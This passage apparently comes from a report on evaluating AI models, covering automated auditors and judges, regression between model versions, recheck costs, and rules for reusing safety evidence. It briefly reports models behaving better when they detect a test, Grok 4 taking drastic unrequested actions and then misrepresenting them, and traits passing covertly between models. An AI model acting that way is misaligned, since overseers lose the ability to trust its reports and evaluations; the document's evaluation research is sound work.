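A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a safeguard needs more work, but it would be poor evidence that a model meets an exact limit. The experiments also covered deployments only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, which is far smaller than the real use of a popular chatbot. The method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, so it extends the evidence to more requests in the same cell, but not from English to Swahili or from chat to tool use.

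### Auditing with Petri and Bloom

Forecasting still requires someone to decide what to ask and how to recognize a bad answer. Anthropic has built two free tools that give much of this work to language models. The first, Petri, came out in October 2025. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 *seeds*, written instructions that each describe a situation to test.

People write the seeds. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), they spend most of their time thinking of possible behaviors and situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They draft seeds for the promising ideas, drop those that are redundant or unclear, and try the rest on a few models. Then they read the resulting conversations and revise any seed that made the test go wrong. Version 2.0 added 70 seeds, for a total of 181.

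A language model called the auditor carries out each seed. If the seed calls for an accounting assistant that comes across evidence of fraud, the auditor writes background instructions for the model under test and then plays the employer. It also simulates the tools, so when the model under test searches a mailbox, the auditor invents the emails. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on a fixed list of qualities, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

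For version 2.0, two auditors each ran all 181 seeds, producing 362 transcripts per model tested. Three judge models scored each transcript. At 15 minutes per transcript, a person would need about 90 hours to read one model's transcripts. People can use the scores to start with the most worrying transcripts, and reading 20 of those would take five hours. Anthropic advertises that researchers can test many ideas about a model with "only minutes of hands-on effort". That probably leaves out much of the time spent thinking of ideas and revising the seeds.

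Anthropic released the second tool, Bloom, in December 2025. Petri explores many kinds of behavior, whereas Bloom measures how often a model shows one kind that the researcher has chosen. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four automated stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behavior, along with any example transcripts, and works out how the behavior might arise and why it matters.
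2. It writes detailed scenarios meant to provoke the behavior.
3. A model acts out the scenarios with the model under test, playing the user and the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and another judge writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. People do most of their work at the beginning, when they describe the behavior, run a small sample, check that the scenarios test the right thing and adjust the settings.

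Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, including sabotage and going along with a user's delusions. Preparing and generating the tests took only a few days. They produced 300 transcripts for each model and behavior, or 19,200 in total. Reading them all would take one person 4,800 hours, or three years of work, so the time saved depends largely on trusting the automated judge.

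### How well do the judges agree with people?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most often when the behavior was clearly present or clearly absent. This is helpful because the main result depends on whether each score falls above or below a threshold.

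But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviors, so there were only three or four for each. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that these two Claude models made. A reviewer who wants to use Bloom for a new behavior therefore needs to check the judge again. Automated graders can agree with people much less often than this. In Seah and colleagues' agent tests, they disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks.

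Petri uses three judge models from different companies, which protects against one model's peculiarities but not against a mistake that all three make. The account of version 2.0 gives no figure for how closely the judges agree with people.

Reviewers can correct an average for a judge's mistakes the way Zhang, Dorner and Hardt corrected benchmark scores. Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 transcripts, and people read 200 of them chosen at random. If the judge passed 88% of those 200 but people pass only 80%, the judge is too lenient by about 8 points, and the corrected pass rate is about 82%. Reading the sample takes 50 hours, compared with 2,500 for all the transcripts. The correction gives a better average but doesn't identify the bad transcripts that the judge passed outside the sample.

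People also have to check the judge in each language it works in. Running all 362 Petri transcripts in 30 languages would produce 10,860 transcripts, and reading them would take about 2,700 hours. Checking only 40 per language would take 300 hours, but the human work would still grow with the number of languages. Even if the judge agreed with people on all 40 transcripts in a language, it could still be wrong about 7% of the time in that language.

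### Does the model behave as it would in real use?

An automated test can also give the wrong answer if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. Together, these changes reduced signs that Claude models had recognized the test by a median of 47.3%. But they also hid some of the temptations among ordinary material, and some models failed to notice them, so a lower rate of bad behavior might mean only that the model overlooked the temptations.

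In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real background instructions, tool descriptions and program code. The share of comparisons in which the audit seemed more realistic than a transcript of real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so in this case, at least, the less realistic tests had not given a misleading result.

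Petri's third version, which also includes Bloom, has an add-on from Meridian Labs called *Dish*. It runs the audit inside the actual software, or harness, of coding agents such as Claude Code, with the harness's real instructions and tools. This makes the test closer to one particular product, but reviewers have to run it separately for each harness they care about. Greater realism can therefore bring back some of the separate testing that a generic test avoided. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company can regard its results as neutral.

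### New kinds of failure, or new examples of known ones?

Anthropic writes that Petri "surfaces new instances of misalignment", which is a weaker claim than finding new kinds of misalignment. Bloom starts from a behavior that someone has already described, so it isn't meant to find new kinds. Petri is less restricted because its auditor can follow up on whatever the model does, but people still choose the situation and decide beforehand which qualities the judge scores.

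Petri helped Anthropic's researchers find a pattern in the behavior of Grok 4, a model from xAI. The model's scores for deceiving users were unusually high. When the researchers read the transcripts Petri had produced, they found that the model often took drastic steps nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. Both faults were already on the judge's list, but the researchers connected them by reading the transcripts.

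The choice of models for the automated roles also affects what the tests find. Gupta and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. It scored about 6 points higher for this habit than an ordinary model when Opus 4.1 played the user, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. When they had several models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. A team that relies on one model to write and act out its tests may therefore miss the same things every time.

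A test can also cover fewer situations than its number of transcripts suggests. At one of Bloom's settings, a set of 50 consists of ten scenarios and four variations of each. The variations help to show whether a small change affects the model's behavior, but they provide little evidence of how it would behave in a scenario outside those ten.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could recognize unusual behavior by using hidden instructions to give models ten different quirks. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of them from ordinary models. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. But in each case they told Bloom which quirk to look for. Testing discovery would mean hiding a fault that the seed writers had not thought of, such as the misconduct that Dubiński and colleagues could trigger by mentioning fishing trips, and seeing whether the auditor found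 it.

Once someone has thought of a test situation, or seed, software can repeat it across hundreds of subjects and languages. The human work of writing seeds therefore grows with the number of different ways a model might fail, and much less with the number of combinations of subject and language. A new language may need few new seeds, but a new tool that lets the model spend money may need dozens, and people still have to think of most of them.

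## How much must be checked again when a new model replaces an old one?

Reviewers can use the same questions and standards on every later model, but they can't assume the results will be the same. Retraining a model to improve it in some cells can unintentionally change its behavior in others. A *recheck* is a new test of a cell that an earlier model passed. If every new model needs a full recheck, then the more cells earlier models passed, the more tests the developer has to repeat with each release.

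Customers can delay rechecking by staying with a model they have already tested, but only until the developer retires it. Anthropic regularly retires older models as it launches new ones, and requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A hospital whose booking agent runs on a retired model has to switch to another model and check whether the agent still behaves as it did.

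### Right answers that a better model gets wrong

A *negative flip* is a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures negative flips as a share of all the questions in a test. If positive flips are counted the same way, then

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

A 2-point gain in average accuracy could mean that 2% of the answers became right and none became wrong, or that 14% became right and 12% became wrong. The second case would need much more rechecking.

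Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips between successive versions of small open models. The table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3. The last column is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong.

| Test | Change in average score | Right answers lost |
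|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | +7.5 points | 5.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | +1.2 points | 12.0% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | +2.8 points | 13.5% |
| Multiple choice, many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Multiple choice, graduate science (GPQA) | +4.5 points | 41.5% |

The average score rose on every test, but on each one the new model, Qwen3, got some questions wrong that the old model, Qwen2.5, had answered correctly. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. These losses were smallest in school mathematics, where the old model had been right about nine times in ten. On MMLU-Pro it had been right only about 42% of the time, and some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses that a new model would not necessarily repeat.

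Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times to separate real changes from luck. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points. The new model was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%, but chance could have made that many questions look worse. For the Llama models, a quarter of the questions that seemed to flip on a single try had not reliably changed, and 42% of the questions that had reliably changed did not flip on a single try. Counts based on one answer per question, like Sheng and Lu's, are therefore rough.

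Compared with the models they replaced, Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and Qwen3 did worse in law. The changes on individual questions in one family were almost unrelated to those in the other (a correlation of 0.11). A reviewer therefore can't use one company's update to decide what to recheck after another's.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied newer commercial models on grading, a task that matters to reviewers. The models rated each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and a rating counted as right if it matched a person's. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28.0% of the ratings went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's right ratings, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all ratings. GPT-4o Mini had been right about 58% of the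 time, so GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of those right ratings wrong.

That result came from a prompt that asked directly for a rating. With a second prompt, which made the model work through a list of questions about the passage, the same update lost 11.5% and average accuracy rose slightly. An update can therefore help one user and harm another who gives the model the same task in different words. A team that relies on automated graders also has to recheck them whenever it changes the model they run on.

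Some updates change much less. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, 3.5 to 3.8, within three and a half months in 2026. Between the last two, only 2.3% of the ratings went from right to wrong, at least with the direct prompt. A light recheck might have been enough for that update, but no one could know that before running the test.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

The best-known measurements of this kind come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to work out step by step whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. The average response shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version did not show its steps as asked. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to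 76.2%.

The first version of the paper had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", usually without doing the divisions needed to check. They argued that the model's behavior had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability. They also objected to the programming test, which failed the June version for adding text around its code and never checked whether the code was correct.

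The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites. In that test, the March version also recognized most of the composites. Its results may differ between the two tests because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew from all composites, including ones like 16,450 that are obviously not prime. In both tests, the June version called nearly every number composite.

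The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 got worse, but it doesn't remove the need to recheck. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a change in behavior can break a product even if the model still has the ability the product needs. A developer who relied on the March version to show its steps would have had to find a new prompt in June.

### Why reviewers can't retest only what changed

Engineers who change an ordinary program also risk breaking something else, but they can often work out which tests to repeat. A tool records which parts of the program each test uses. If an engineer changes the function that calculates sales tax, the tool selects only the tests that use that function. It skips a test of the login page, for example, because the result should be the same as before.

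A neural network has no separate function for tax. Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for many kinds of question, so a record of which tests use which parameters would link nearly every test to nearly every change. Even a small adjustment can have wide effects. Li, Yong and Bach's English training also lowered toxicity in other languages, and narrow training on bad advice can lead to misconduct in other areas.

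Developers know what they added to the training data, which suggests what to recheck first. If they added medical conversations, they should start with the medical cells. But they can't infer from the additions that the legal cells are unaffected.

### Comparing old and new answers

Reviewers can give the new model the old questions and compare its answers with those that people have already judged. If an answer has the same meaning as before, the old verdict still applies, so people need to read only the answers that differ. Suppose a team has 24 judged answers in each of 600 cells, or 14,400 in total. Judging a new set at five minutes per answer would take 1,200 hours. If a tenth of the new answers differ in meaning, judging those would take 120 hours.

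Comparing the old and new models is much more informative when reviewers know which of the old answers were right. Sheng and Lu measured how far the two models differed on each MMLU-Pro question and ranked the questions by that difference. Among questions the old model had got right, 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models, a question the new model got wrong (a negative flip) ranked above one it still got right. This is because any changed answer to such a question must be wrong. Among all questions, without knowing which old answers were right, the figure fell to between 67% and 77%, because many of the changes were improvements.

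Free-text answers are harder to compare. Two good pieces of medical advice may share few words, so a second model has to compare their meanings, and people have to check its results. For mathematics and programming, Sheng and Lu looked for measurements that would predict a flip, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. No measurement worked best for every task and every update. Most also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which customers of commercial models may not have.

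Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly improved the overall score in only one of three examples, because the old model got some of those questions wrong when the new one would have answered them correctly. A customer can use this method only until the developer retires the old model.

Comparing the old and new models' answers finds only changes, so it can't reveal a fault that both models have. It also gives no information about cells that have no stored questions.

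### The yearly cost

A simple formula gives the human work of review in a year:

yearly hours = g × h × (rB + N)

Here g is the number of new models per year, h is the hours needed per cell, B is the number of old cells, r is the share of old cells that reviewers recheck, and N is the number of new cells each model adds. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, each cell takes two hours, there are 600 old cells, and each model adds 30 new cells.

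| Share of old cells rechecked | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5,040 |
| 50% | 2,640 |
| 10% | 720 |
| None | 240 |

Rechecking everything would take a little over three people, each working 1,600 hours a year. Rechecking 10% would take less than half of one person's time.

The formula holds B fixed for simplicity, but in practice the new cells of one model become old cells for the next. If B grew by 30 with each release, the total with full rechecking would rise from 5,400 hours in the first year to 6,360 in the second. If only 10% of old cells were rechecked, the total would rise from 756 hours to 852.

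The saving depends on choosing the right cells. Suppose an update breaks six of the 600 cells. If reviewers recheck 60 at random, they have a 53% chance of missing all six. They would do better to recheck the cells where a failure would do the most harm and those where the model's answers have changed a lot, then pick the rest at random.

Two hours per cell is also a light check, enough to judge 24 answers. Even if all 24 are good, that rules out only failure rates above about 12%. In the earlier example, 30 dangerous cells needed 3,000 trials each, or 250 hours per cell. Repeating those trials for four models a year would take 30,000 hours, about six times as much as the light recheck of every cell. Most of the time that could be saved by skipping rechecks is therefore in the cells where skipping them is most dangerous.

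A developer can also reduce the work by releasing fewer models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A pause in public releases lowers g, though any new models used internally still need review.

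### Rules for reusing old evidence

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models.

Those companies agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, says a company may skip the outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Whether a model is "similarly safe" depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that a company need not publish summaries of its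 safety work for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

The benchmark condition assumes that models with similar scores pose similar risks. This is a reasonable starting point for dangerous abilities, since a model that is no better at chemistry than its predecessor probably can't give much more help with a poison. But the flip studies found that two models can have the same average and fail on different questions, and ability benchmarks are weak evidence of how a model will behave. Comparing the two models' answers to the same dangerous requests would give better evidence than comparing their averages.

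Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lets one analysis cover several models. Under the policy, the company publishes a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months rather than with each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it adds one when the model's possible risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models already analyzed.

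The condition for public releases uses capability as a guide to risk. This works better for biological weapons than for misalignment, because retraining could make a model less honest without making it more capable. The condition for internal models handles this better because it refers to risk directly, but someone at Anthropic still has to notice that the model's conduct has changed. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't settle how much ordinary testing a new model needs, for example in Swahili.

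Anthropic also uses its record with earlier models as evidence about new ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four reasons for thinking that the company would have noticed any severe, widespread misalignment, including its experience with prior models and its assessment of the new models themselves. One limitation the report lists is that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", as three-digit addition did in GPT-3.

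Checking more often can also make each check worse. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). The previous round had finished three days late because staff wanted more time to bring out the model's full abilities, and the company wanted to avoid rushing later rounds. However, the longer interval also leaves more time for a model to change between evaluations.

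### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Reusing old evidence is riskier when the old model helped to train the new one. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes answered "cats" when asked for its favorite animal.

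The effect appears to be limited to closely related models, such as a teacher and student that started from the same base model. Number sequences generated by one company's model are therefore unlikely to pass a trait to another company's model. The risk is greater within a single company, where an old model may write training examples for a successor built on the same base.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, the effect may also matter less when developers retrain the whole model. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes them, so the experiments in the 2026 paper used open models.

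If a harmful trait did pass to a successor this way, people reading the training data would see only numbers. Comparing the two models' answers wouldn't reveal the trait either, because both would have it and their answers would match. Reviewers who know of a fault in the old model should therefore test its successor for it directly, even if the training data looks harmless. To look for unnoticed faults, they could also compare the new model with one from another company, which is unlikely to have acquired the same trait from the same teacher.
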